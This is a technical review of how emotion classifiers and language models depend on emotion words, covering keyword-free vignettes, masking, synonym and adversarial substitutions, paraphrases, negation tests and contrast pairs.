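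In one rage vignette, a father discovers that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawal forms. Each vignette has a neutral version of about the same length, with the same characters, objects and setting. In the neutral version of this one, the fund has grown by four per cent and the brother has co-signed the account. Keeman also wrote 48 vignettes with milder emotions and 48 vivid descriptions without human drama, such as a lathe machining brass. The vivid descriptions test whether a model that seems to detect emotion is only detecting vivid writing.

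A rage vignette could not contain words for anger, such as "furious" or "livid", or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the vignettes against the NRC Emotion Lexicon and lists of Plutchik's terms, then against VADER, a lexicon that scores words as positive or negative, and rewrote whatever these checks flagged. In the finished vignettes, 6.0% of the words were NRC emotion words, compared with 7.1% in the neutral versions, and the NRC lexicon barely distinguished the eight emotions.

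Keeman then ran the vignettes through a seven-label classifier fine-tuned from DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa. It gave the intended emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, which would be 10 of the 192, but for 82.5% of a set of keyword-rich texts from crowd-enVENT. Yet it gave the vignettes an average probability of 0.439 of being emotional, compared with 0.236 for the neutral versions and 0.287 for the milder vignettes. Keeman concludes that the classifier detects emotion in the text but can't identify which emotion it is.

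This looks like strong evidence of keyword reliance, but several other things could have lowered the score.

The classifier's seven labels are presumably Ekman's six emotions plus neutral. Rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement and ecstasy each have an obvious counterpart among them. Admiration and vigilance, which are strong forms of trust and anticipation in Plutchik's scheme, don't, and Keeman doesn't say which labels counted as correct for them. If none did, the classifier could get at most 75% of the vignettes right. But it scored above 75% on the keyword-rich texts, where the same limit would apply because there were ten texts for each of the eight emotions. So either some label counted as correct for admiration, vigilance or both, or Keeman scored only some of the emotions. Either way, the mismatch doesn't explain a fall to 5.2%.

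The neutral label probably explains more. If the probability of emotion averages 0.439, neutral averages the remaining 0.561, so it must have been the classifier's first choice for many of the vignettes. Neutral is never the right answer for an emotional vignette, which also explains how the score could fall below the 14.3% that Keeman gives as chance level for seven labels. Labeling every vignette disgust would have scored 12.5%, since one in eight is about loathing.

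A fairer test of whether the classifier can tell the emotions apart would ignore neutral and take the most likely of the other six labels. Keeman doesn't report that score. It might not be much better, because the classifier leaned towards disgust for most of the target emotions.

According to Keeman, the classifier was trained on GoEmotions. If so, it learned from Reddit comments of at most 30 tokens, while the vignette about the college fund has 82 words. The raters of those comments chose neutral when in doubt, so a classifier could easily learn from their labels that text without emotion words is neutral. That would still count as keyword reliance here, but it would come from the way the training data was labeled.

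The vignettes read like literary fiction. After finding the empty account, the father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again, and readers have to work out what this means. All the vignettes are in the third person, whereas the writers in crowd-enVENT describe events from their own lives. The fall from 82.5% to 5.2% therefore combines the effect of missing emotion words with the effects of a different style, length and point of view. Keeman did not try to separate these effects, which one could do by adding "He was furious" to the same vignettes and seeing how far the score recovers.

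Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote every vignette, and the correct label is the emotion he intended. He gives no figures for how often readers recognise it. Many readers of the story about the college fund would choose anger, but others could plausibly choose sadness at the betrayal or disgust at the brother. If readers agreed with the intended label on only half the vignettes, a model that scored 50% would do as well as they did.

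A single author may also habitually pair certain details with particular emotions, such as a gesture he uses mostly for rage, and a model trained on the vignettes could learn these pairings. Keeman acknowledges this and plans to have other clinicians write more items. He also warns that dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", may make loathing partly recognisable.

None of these explanations fully accounts for the 5.2% accuracy. A classifier that can infer emotions from situations should get more than 10 out of 192 right, even on unfamiliar prose. But the result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the missing words.

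The comparison with the neutral versions is better controlled, because each pair shares its characters, setting and approximate length. A classifier that relied only on emotion words would rate both versions about the same. This classifier rated the emotional version higher by 0.20 on average, so it must have responded to something else in the text.

### Telling words

Even without emotion words, a classifier could still rely on other single words. For example, the invented sentence "She moved the urn to the shelf by the window" contains no emotion words, but a model could predict sadness from "urn" alone. The same model would presumably also predict sadness for "She bought the urn at a flea market and made a lamp out of it".

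Keeman's own checks show that the vignettes differ from their neutral versions in this respect. VADER, which mostly adds up the scores of single words, rated the two sets significantly differently. Its negative component averaged 0.031 for the emotional vignettes and 0.011 for the neutral ones. "Death" and "died" each occur eight times in the texts Keeman checked.

Keeman replies that none of the 441 strongly positive or negative words VADER found names an emotion, and that VADER's scores often have the wrong sign. The median vignette about amazement scored negative, and the median vignette about rage scored slightly positive. This is a good reply to the charge that emotion words slipped through, but it doesn't rule out other words that give the emotion away. VADER's scores are fixed in advance, while a model trained on examples can learn that "withdrawal" goes with rage in these stories,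 whatever the word's score in a lexicon.

The obvious control is to train a bag-of-words model on the vignettes, for instance on five of the six kinds of situation, and test it on the sixth. If it could separate the emotional versions from the neutral ones, then a neural classifier could do so without composition. If it could also identify the emotion, the vignettes would be no better than ordinary text for showing that a model understands situations. Keeman reports no such control. Nobody had posted one on the discussion page of the dataset's Hugging Face repository, Keido Labs' *aipsy-affect*, by May 2026, when the only entry was from a file-conversion program.

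The control could do quite well, since a simple model of words and word pairs scored 60 on the masked tweets. But it would have far less to learn from, with only 24 vignettes for each emotion. Shared situations should also make its task harder, because "withdrawal" can appear in stories about both grief and rage.

Removing the telling words too would not solve the problem. Without the urn, the empty account or the brother's signature, there is no event left to react to, so readers could not identify the emotion either. A text has to describe what prompts the emotion, and some of the words it uses will always be more common with one emotion than with another. Removing words can't show whether a model uses "urn" sensibly, because that depends on how the model combines the word with context such as a flea market.

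### Larger language models

The classifier Keeman tested is small. Large language models have read enormous amounts of fiction as well as Reddit, and one would expect them to cope better when the emotion word is missing. (Keeman also reports that probes on the activations of several such models could separate an earlier set of vignettes perfectly from neutral text.)

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) also used masking in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, but with longer texts and many more labels. For their dataset, EXPRESS, they collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which writers named their own feelings, in phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. They masked that word and asked 14 language models to supply it. The posts average 259 words, and the masked words include 251 different emotions.

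GPT-4o, the best of the ten models they prompted, found the exact word 31% of the time. To give credit for near misses, Shu and colleagues also turned every word into ten yes-or-no values from the NRC lexicon, one for each of Plutchik's eight emotions and two for positive and negative tone. GPT-4o matched all ten values in 39% of cases. Adding four similar posts to the prompt as examples raised these figures to 36% and 44%. Asking models to reason step by step made most of them worse.

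The exact word is hard to guess, so these scores are less poor than they look. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, found it 32% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Shu and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's training, which consists of filling gaps in text. RoBERTa seems unlikely to understand people's feelings better than GPT-4o does, and GPT-4o had the higher average F1 over the ten values, at 0.71 to RoBERTa's 0.66.

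Expert judgments make the low scores look even less serious. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts in which GPT-4o had chosen a word with different values from the writer's. They asked three emotion researchers which word fitted better, without telling them whose was whose. A majority preferred the model's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. In 5 posts a majority found both equally suitable, and in 22 there was no majority. The experts often disagreed with one another. Many of the model's supposed errors were therefore plausible emotions for the situation.

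In another respect, the task is too easy. The masking covers only statements about the writer's own feelings that match certain patterns, so other emotion words stay in the post. In one post about getting a film role, "afraid" is masked but "scared" is not. In another, "depressed" is masked but "my depression" remains. A keyword spotter could fill both gaps roughly correctly. Neither a high nor a low score on EXPRESS would show whether a model can do without emotion words.

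*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in English and Chinese, with 60 items for each task. The models had to choose from 62 emotions, and only an exact match with the experts' answer counted as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models on three of the tasks in English.

| Model | Apparent emotion | Emotion predicted from a situation | Hidden emotion |
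|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 55 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 50 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 51 | 33 |
| Grok 4 | 53 | 39 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 32 | 26 |

All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones, in both languages. The gap ranged from 16 to 28 percentage points in English and from 4 to 22 in Chinese. Lv and colleagues call hidden emotions a universal bottleneck.

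The missing emotion words may not fully explain this result, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. In the apparent task, people describe their own experiences. One newcomer to a big city says that his colleagues fall silent when he enters the room. The correct answer is loneliness, though he never uses that word or any other word for a feeling. The hidden task consists of conversations in which sarcasm or politeness hides what someone feels. In one, a wife who has found out that her husband is deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend asks whether he would like her to leave them alone. Taken literally, her question is a polite offer. The models have to recognise that the words conflict with the feeling, which is a different skill from identifying a feeling without emotion words.

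The middle column is closer to a removal test, because the models predict how someone will feel from the situation, without explicit signs of emotion. In one item, a young woman comes home to find her brother's classmates laughing at an old video of her playing a princess, and the correct answer is shame or embarrassment. GPT-5 was right 55% of the time, five points below its score for apparent emotions. With 60 items per task, the margin of error on this difference is about 17 points, so there may be no real difference.

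Guessing among 62 emotions would almost never give the right one, so the better models can often name an emotion without an emotion word, which the small classifier in Keeman's test almost never managed. The items could still contain other words that hint at the emotion, such as "laughing" and "princess", though it isn't obvious how a list of such words would lead to shame rather than joy.

### A classifier that passes and still relies on keywords

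A low score on keyword-free text is evidence that a model relies on keywords only if readers recognise the intended emotion in the same texts and the model succeeds once the emotion word is put back. Suppose readers name the right emotion in 80 of 100 vignettes, and in 95 when each vignette ends with a sentence such as "He was furious". If a model goes from 20 to 90, the word adds 70 correct answers for the model but only 15 for readers, so the model relies on it too much. If the model goes from 20 to 30, it does badly on these vignettes with or without the word, and the missing word isn't its main problem.

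A high score that telling words can't explain means that the model can infer an emotion from a situation. The model may still not do so when an emotion word is present. For example, a classifier could return anger whenever it finds a word such as "furious", and process the whole text only when it finds no emotion word. It would do as well as the sentence reader from the first section on keyword-free text, but it would label "I am not furious any more" as anger.

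## What happens when the emotion words are replaced by other words?

One can swap an emotion word for a synonym, such as "livid" for "furious", instead of removing it. The swap shouldn't change the label, and the flip rate is the share of predictions that do change.

### A test set with unfamiliar phrases

Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, tested something similar without editing any texts. They divided their data so that the training and test sets had none of the most telling phrases in common:

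1. They trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, on all the documents, using phrases of one to five words. For each class, they kept the phrases whose weight most exceeded their lowest weight in any class. They began with 1,500 phrases per class for film reviews and 150 for abstracts of scientific papers.
2. For each class, they built a graph that links every phrase to the documents containing it.
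3. They found the graph's connected components, which are groups with no links between them. The documents in the largest component became the training set, and all the others became the test set. If this left too few test documents, they repeated the process with fewer phrases.

Suppose one review contains "fantastic movie" and "absolutely amazing", a second contains only "absolutely amazing", and a third only "very impressive". The first two share a phrase, so they go into the same set, here the training set, while the third goes into the test set. Most individual words still occur in both sets.

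The table shows the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM, the best of the standard models tested, on a random split and on the phrase-disjoint split. The last two columns show its accuracy on the phrase-disjoint split after two changes to the training.

| Data | Random split | Phrase-disjoint split | With keyword anonymisation | With adaptive word dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 91.4 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
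| Film reviews, 5 classes | 64.8 | 48.9 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Paper abstracts, 127 classes | 67.8 | 46.5 | 48.7 | 49.1 |

The LSTM's accuracy fell by 8.3, 15.9 and 21.3 points on the new split. (Sachan and colleagues give the second drop as 18.9, which doesn't match the accuracies they report.) The accuracy of a logistic regression on counts of words and short phrases fell only slightly more, by 9.9, 18.1 and 24.6 points. This suggests the LSTM also depended heavily on phrases it had memorised.

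Some of the drop may come from other differences between the training and test reviews. Long reviews contain more phrases, so they are more likely to end up in the largest component, and the test reviews were shorter than the training reviews. A review with none of the listed phrases has no links, so it presumably went into the test set too. Such reviews may also be harder for people, but Sachan and colleagues didn't compare their models with readers. They also didn't use any emotion data.

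Keyword anonymisation makes the telling phrases unreliable during training. It replaces one random word in such a phrase with a placeholder, and gives the placeholder a new random vector each time, so that the model can't learn anything from it. Adaptive word dropout needs no list of phrases. It tracks A(w), the average size of the gradient for word w, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to that word. It then hides the word during training with probability

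P(w) = 1 − √(t / A(w)),

where t is a small constant. If t is 0.001, a word with an average of 0.004 disappears half the time, and one with an average of 0.1 disappears 90% of the time.

Dropout recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on the two-class reviews and about an eighth on the abstracts. It lowered accuracy on the random split by less than one point. The model could therefore do nearly as well on ordinary data while depending less on the words it relied on most, but ordinary training did nothing to reduce that reliance.

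Transformers have the same weakness. In *MASKER* (2020), Moon, Mo and colleagues trained BERT to predict masked keywords from their context, and to make low-confidence predictions when much of the context was missing. For a classifier trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews, this reduced the gap in accuracy between the two from 19.2% to 10.9%. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports that training with masking also helps classifiers handle synonyms, though mainly when the synonyms replace at least half of the eligible words.

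### Flip rates on emotional tweets

Most other tests edit the test texts. A synonym test replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus or a language model. A misspelling test changes a few letters, as in "furiuos". Readers barely notice the change, but it can split the word into fragments that carry little meaning for the model. A paraphrase test rewrites the whole text, usually with a language model or by translating it into another language and back. None of these tests needs labelled data, because each compares the model's answer to the edited text with its answer to the original.

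In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on two fine-tuned sentence encoders (transformers that turn a whole sentence into one vector), using the public tweet dataset with six emotions. The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Edit | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for 20% of the words | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| Keyboard errors, at a rate of 5% | 21.2 | 22.3 |
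| All words in random order | 14.6 | 16.8 |

The same synonym edit changed only 1 to 3% of predictions on film reviews, news articles and short questions. Chavan and colleagues don't explain why the tweets were affected more. It is probably because the edit replaced adjectives and adverbs, and the emotion word in a tweet beginning "i feel" is usually an adjective. The tweets were short, but that can't be the whole reason, because they averaged 19 words and the questions only 10.

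Shuffling all the words in a tweet changed fewer labels than replacing a fifth of them, so these classifiers rely more on which words a tweet contains than on how they fit together. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the software chose replacements that occur in similar contexts to the original words, and these can include opposites such as "happy" and "sad". Some of the changed labels may therefore be correct, because the replacements changed the tweet's emotion.

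Chavan and colleagues chose at random which words to replace. An adversarial attack instead searches for the replacement that most disrupts the classifier's output, so its flip rates are much higher. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) compares ten attacks on a DistilBERT classifier trained on the same tweets. The attacks flipped between 48% and 97% of predictions while changing 7 to 12% of the words, which is one or two words in an average tweet.

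The search itself explains part of this. If each replacement independently has a 5% chance of changing the label, an attack that can try 30 of them has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of finding at least one that works. A figure from such a search describes the worst case, so it isn't comparable with the 17 to 20% for random replacements.

Many of the replacements also aren't synonyms. In a tweet containing "made a wonderful new friend", replacing "wonderful" with "nasty" counted as a successful attack, although a reader would change the label too. Replacing it with "beautiful" didn't change the prediction, but "lovely" did. The paper doesn't give the new label, but this dataset has a separate label for love, so "lovely" may have moved the prediction from joy to love, which would be a clear case of keyword reliance.

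In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge the word substitutions made by four attack methods on BERT, and estimated that 96 to 99% of the resulting attacks didn't preserve the meaning. This report counts a changed prediction as a fault only if readers still give the edited text its original label. Neither of the studies on tweets reports readers' labels for the edited texts.

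### Paraphrases and language models

A paraphrase can also change the emotion. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts compared sentences with GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, and 51.6% of the sentences they had classed as taboo became merely informal. An angry tweet might likewise become an annoyed one, which matters for label sets like GoEmotions, where anger and annoyance are separate. Automatic similarity checks don't reliably catch such changes. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) describes paraphrases that scored as very similar to the original but differed in sentiment. However, a sentiment classifier measured that difference, and it may itself have been reacting to single words.

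When a paraphrase keeps the sentiment but changes the classifier's label, the new label may be correct. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, had two small language models paraphrase 5,000 reviews of restaurants and other services. The paraphrasing changed between 11.5% and 17.7% of the sentiment labels, yet the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets rose from 82.2% on the original reviews to 88.0% on one model's paraphrases and 86.0% on the other's.

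In the first case 573 labels changed, and the rise in accuracy implies about 290 more corrections than new errors. But Shroff counts 291 improvements and 282 losses, which would have left the accuracy almost unchanged. Shroff attributes the rise to the paraphrases expressing sentiment more plainly and typically. If so, paraphrasing could even help a keyword spotter, by putting an explicit emotion word where the original only hinted at the emotion.

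No published study appears to give flip rates for the language models of 2025 or 2026 on an emotion dataset. The closest results are for sentiment and older models. In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024), synonym attacks on ChatGPT succeeded for 36% of Amazon reviews and 52% of the shorter texts in SST, a film review dataset. Misspellings had much less effect. Some of the synonyms probably changed the sentiment of the text itself, as has happened in synonym attacks on BERT.

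Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Each test checked whether a model's answers to an original text and an edited version were related as expected. A paraphrase, for example, should get the same answer as the original. On average, 18% of the tests failed. Cho and colleagues examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors by the model, which would put the true error rate nearer 11%.

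Newer work shows that rewording still matters, but on other tasks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) covers 23 language models on general benchmarks. For one large Mistral model, synonyms changed the accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 9.4 points, while changes to the sentence structure changed it by only 2.0. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that 13 models often answered one wording of a factual or mathematical question correctly and another incorrectly. Rewording probably affects emotion labels too, but the size of the effect could be quite different, since a synonym for "furious" is itself strong evidence of anger.

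### Do models that rely on fewer words flip more easily?

Replacing random words should affect a classifier more if it relies on one keyword than if it relies on many words. For example, one model might classify a 20-word text by a single word, while another gives equal weight to ten words and keeps its answer as long as at least five of them remain. If we replace four random words with synonyms outside both models' vocabularies, the first model loses its only evidence in 20% of cases. The second loses at most four of its ten words, so its answer never changes.

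*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) describes an attack that needed to change fewer than 10% of the words to fool a model, and infers that models judge long reviews by only a few words. But the attack picks the words that matter most, and even 5% of a 235-word film review is about a dozen words. Human readers might also change their minds about a review if someone replaced its dozen most telling words.

*TextShield* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for a link between attribution scores and attacks that change words. The gradient an attack uses to choose how to change a word is also a common attribution score, so a small change to a high-scoring word has a large effect on the model's output. This holds for words within one model. It doesn't imply that a model whose scores are concentrated on fewer words will change its prediction more often than another model.

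No study seems to have measured both how concentrated a model's attribution scores are and how often its predictions flip. Such a study would have to compare several models on the same texts, because short texts have fewer words to rely on. It would also have to check which synonyms each model recognizes. The model that relies on a single word flips its prediction in 20% of cases if it recognizes none of the synonyms, but never if it recognizes them all.

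### An unknown word or an ignored context

A flip can mean that the model hasn't learned the new word, that it doesn't use the rest of the text, or both. The table shows what four imaginary classifiers would do if all of them had learned "furious" but only some had learned "livid".

| Knows "livid" | Uses the context | "I am livid about this" | "I am livid that he read my diary out to the whole class" |
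|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | anger | anger |
| yes | no | anger | anger |
| no | yes | neutral | anger |
| no | no | neutral | neutral |

A classifier that misses the anger in "I am livid" may not know the word. A reader who had never seen "livid" would also struggle with that sentence, but would recognise the anger in a longer one that described what had happened. A classifier that misses the anger in both sentences doesn't know the word and also fails to infer the emotion from the event. A tester can check for these two faults separately by giving the model the synonym in a short sentence such as "I am livid", and then the event without any emotion word.

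More varied training data can teach a classifier words it is missing. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) describes using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to paraphrase training texts for emotion classifiers. When emotion words are replaced, a classifier trained this way may change its label less often simply because it has learned more keywords.

The first two rows of the table are identical, so a low flip rate doesn't prove that a model uses the whole sentence. A word spotter that recognized the synonyms would have a flip rate of zero.

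Averages can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) defines κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts in which replacing a single word with w can change the predicted label. The model's robustness ρ is 1 minus the average of κ over the whole vocabulary. Suppose 50 emotion words in a vocabulary of 10,000 can each change 90% of the correct predictions, and no other word can change any. The robustness is still 1 − (50 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 99.55%.

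Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, found that a DistilBERT sentiment classifier handled synonyms well but usually missed negation. They edited about 200 short reviews and checked whether the model's predictions changed. Synonyms changed none of the predictions, and misspellings changed 1.5%. The synonyms came from a fixed list of pairs such as "good" and "great", which were surely in the model's vocabulary, and reviews with no listed word presumably stayed the same. Adding a negation should have reversed the sentiment, but it changed only 28.5% of the predictions. Some of the negated sentences were barely English, so this figure may somewhat understate the model's performance.

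## What happens when the emotion word stays but the meaning changes?

Karanam and Bhargav tested a sentiment classifier that handled every synonym but missed most of the negations. A negated sentence such as "I am not furious any more" is a conflict case because it keeps the emotion word but changes the meaning.

Conflict cases keep the emotion word and vary the rest of the text to test whether the word is sufficient for a prediction, which removing the word can't show. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing a word shows only whether it is necessary, and a good model's prediction should often change when the word does. If readers stop seeing anger in a conflict case but the model still predicts it, the word is more sufficient for the model than for the readers, and the model's reliance on it is a fault.

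### Edits that keep the word

All rows of the table except the last are based on one angry sentence. The last row adds the emotion word to a neutral sentence, "The new schedule is on the wall".

| Edit | Example | What the writer probably feels |
|---|---|---|
| None | I am furious about the new schedule. | anger |
| Negation | I am not furious about the new schedule. | neutral, perhaps mild annoyance |
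| Amplifier | I am absolutely furious about the new schedule. | anger |
| Downtoner | I am a little furious about the new schedule. | anger, but less of it |
| Past | I was furious about the new schedule until I read it. | neutral or relief |
| Hypothetical | I would be furious if they changed the schedule. | neutral |
| Another person | My manager is furious about the new schedule. | neutral |
| Quotation | The leaflet asks, "Furious about the new schedule?" | neutral |
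| Sarcasm | Oh, I'm furious that the new schedule gives me every Friday off. | joy |
| Word added to neutral text | The new schedule is on the wall after a week of furious typing. | neutral |

The word spotter returns anger for every row.

Amplifiers and downtoners can test whether a model keeps its label when the emotion stays the same, as it usually does when only the intensity changes. According to research cited in *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis* (2019), degree adverbs have no sentiment of their own and only strengthen or weaken the word they modify. A model that drops the label anger when "furious" becomes "absolutely furious" is therefore unstable, and its changed answers on other sentences may not come from understanding them. With the GoEmotions labels, though, "a little furious" could rightly move from anger to annoyance.

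The right answer for some rows depends on what the labels mean. In crowd-enVENT, the label is an emotion the writer felt during a past event, so "I was furious" should get anger. In the headline about the helicopter, the officials are angry, not the journalist. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes between the emotion an author feels, the one the author expresses, the one readers think the author has, and the one readers feel themselves. A tester has to decide whose emotion counts, and at what time, before writing any items. Otherwise a model may fail the test even though it labels the text as it was trained to.

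Adding an emotion word can change the correct label. Joshi and colleagues note that adding "the movie is brilliant" to a neutral review will probably make it positive. Adding "I am furious" to the note about the schedule should likewise change its label to angry, but adding "furious typing" shouldn't. Both additions are worth testing, because a model whose label changes for neither may just not have learned the word.

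Several of these edits resemble items in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. The abilities include handling negation, the order of events, and who does what to whom. In a sentiment example from *Multilingual CheckList* (2022), "This is not a great aircraft" should be labeled negative or neutral, so a model fails only if it labels the sentence positive. Accepting more than one answer makes even more sense for emotions, because a negation rules out one emotion more clearly than it indicates another.

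### What "not happy" means in tweets

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations*, Strohm and Klinger (2018) tried to measure which emotion a word expresses when it is modified in these ways. They collected 1.44 million tweets with hashtags such as #happy and #rage and used the hashtags as labels for Ekman's six emotions.

They first had to determine which words a modifier applies to. The simplest of three methods worked best. It assumes that a modifier affects the next two words, unless a punctuation mark or a word like "but" comes first. For negations, this rule reached an F1 of 91 on tweets that one author had annotated by hand.

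They then built a model with weights that people can read. It counts the words that the NRC lexicon links to each of the six emotions, and keeps separate counts for unmodified, amplified, downtoned and negated words. If xₘ holds the six counts for modifier type m, the scores for the six emotions are

e(x) = Σₘ Wₘᵀ xₘ,

and the emotion with the highest score becomes the label. Each W is a six-by-six table of weights. One cell in the table for negated words, for example, is the amount that a negated joy word adds to the score for sadness. To set the weights, Strohm and Klinger made random changes and kept those that improved F1 on a balanced set of 6,000 tweets.

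A negated joy word added 1.2 to sadness and 0.7 to disgust, and a negated sadness word added 1.0 to joy. One tweet tagged #happy, for example, was about eating cheesecake without feeling guilty. Negated fear words didn't flip in this way. Some people wrote "Don't worry" and added the hashtag #worry, so a tweet meant to calm others was labeled as fear.

So "not happy" leaned towards sadness, but it doesn't have to mean sad. Negated emotion words had lower weights overall than unmodified ones, which Strohm and Klinger take as evidence that a negated emotion word sometimes expresses no emotion. Their model could not predict "no emotion", because every tweet in the collection had an emotion hashtag and there was no neutral label. Someone who was merely "not happy with the font" had little reason to add #sad, so their tweet wouldn't have been in the data.

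Amplifiers mostly made the original emotion stand out more. Amplifying a joy word doubled its weight for joy and lowered its weight for anger from −0.1 to −3.8. Downtoners reduced a word's weight but kept its emotion, except in phrases such as "little surprise", which work like negations.

Accounting for modifiers made little difference to ordinary scores. Strohm and Klinger marked the modified words in a bag-of-words classifier, so that a negated "happy" counted as a different word from a plain "happy". Macro F1 rose from 52.3 to 52.9 on all test tweets, and from 47.2 to 48.7 on the one tweet in eight that contained a negation. It rose by 5.5 points on tweets with downtoners, but more than half of that gain came from disgust, where the classifier found four of the 25 tweets instead of one.

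### Contrast pairs

A classifier can therefore ignore negation and still score almost as well on an ordinary test set. About a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, according to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), but *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) found that seven of eight corpora had about half that rate or much less. Most of the negations in the corpora were unimportant. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) calls a negation unimportant if removing it leaves the label unchanged. Its example is a reviewer who got a headache from "this meaningless downer". "Meaningless" counts as the negation, and the review is still negative without it. RoBERTa did substantially worse on the important negations.

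To make a contrast pair, someone who knows the task takes a text from the ordinary test set and makes a small edit that changes the correct label, such as turning "I am furious about the new schedule" into "I am no longer furious about the new schedule". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes adversarial examples as almost the opposite, since they change the model's answer while the correct label stays the same. People write contrast pairs without looking at any particular model, so the same pairs can be used to test different models.

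A pair should count as solved only if the model gets both texts right. On 100 pairs of an angry text and a neutral one that both contain "furious", the word spotter labels every text as anger, so its accuracy is 50% but it solves no pairs. A model that guesses between anger and neutral at random would also have an accuracy of about 50%, but would solve about 25 pairs.

Solved pairs are weaker evidence than unsolved ones, because the people writing the pairs can't think of every edit. The set should include negations that don't change the emotion, such as "I'm not joking, I am furious", to catch a bag-of-words model that counts "not" as evidence against anger. It should also include negated words for pleasant emotions, since a model may have learned to treat "not" as a sign of unpleasant emotion.

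*On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) hints that classifiers may treat negation words themselves as criticism. It describes BERT models that were trained on whole reviews and then used to classify single sentences. In negative reviews, the models labeled as negative 65% of the sentences that contained positive words, so those words alone did not determine the label. They also labeled as negative 89% of the sentences that contained negations. Most of those sentences may well have been negative, because reviewers who dislike something often write that it isn't good. But a model that treated "not" itself as criticism would produce the same figure, and the labels come from the models, not from readers.

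### Negation in current language models

Large language models still struggle with negation in other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question in its ordinary form and in a negated form, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They took factual, logical and visual questions from six existing benchmarks and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". Among the questions a model first answered correctly, they counted how often negation changed its answer.

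GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%. In the rest, they repeated an answer that the negation had ruled out. The six open models changed their answers in 29% to 63% of cases. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always in the right category, such as a different city for a question about a city.

These rates probably overstate how badly the models would handle negation in emotional text. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model that treated the "not" as a mistake would also answer Madrid. "I am not furious any more" is an ordinary sentence. However, the open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If emotion labels follow the same pattern, models will miss negation most often with the strongest emotion words.

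*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar gap on its own prompts, with nearly perfect accuracy for most models on the affirmative versions and much lower accuracy on the negated ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy also differed dramatically depending on whether the same content was negated with a prefix or with the word "not". A test that uses only "not" could therefore misrepresent how a model handles "unhappy" or "no longer happy".

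A word's usual meaning can also influence some models even when the text defines the word differently. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes tests modelled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. The prompts gave familiar words new meanings, as a glossary or the rules of a game might. In small open models, the old meaning interfered in 70% of cases where the new meaning was the opposite of the old one, and in 92% where it was arbitrary. The expected rate would be about 50% if the old meaning had no influence.

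No comparable negation test seems to exist for emotion or sentiment in the language models of 2026. The nearest figure is still the one from Karanam and Bhargav, whose DistilBERT classifier is far smaller than those models. A few hundred contrast pairs would be enough to fill this gap.

### Who feels it, and who doesn't mean it

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) presents CHIARO, a dataset of 1,000 scenes in which one event causes a pleasant emotion in one person and an unpleasant one in another. In one scene, a child happily kicks the seat in front of her and the passenger in it grows angry. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes from Reddit stories and was not allowed to use about seventy words and phrases that reveal emotions. Two annotators then chose an emotion for each person from a list of ten.

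The best of seven language models, GPT-5.5, reached a macro F1 of 67.3. Its results for the individual emotions imply that it got 60% of the pleasant emotions and 77% of the unpleasant ones right. Before they settled their differences, the annotators had agreed with each other on 84% of the pleasant emotions and 88.5% of the unpleasant ones.

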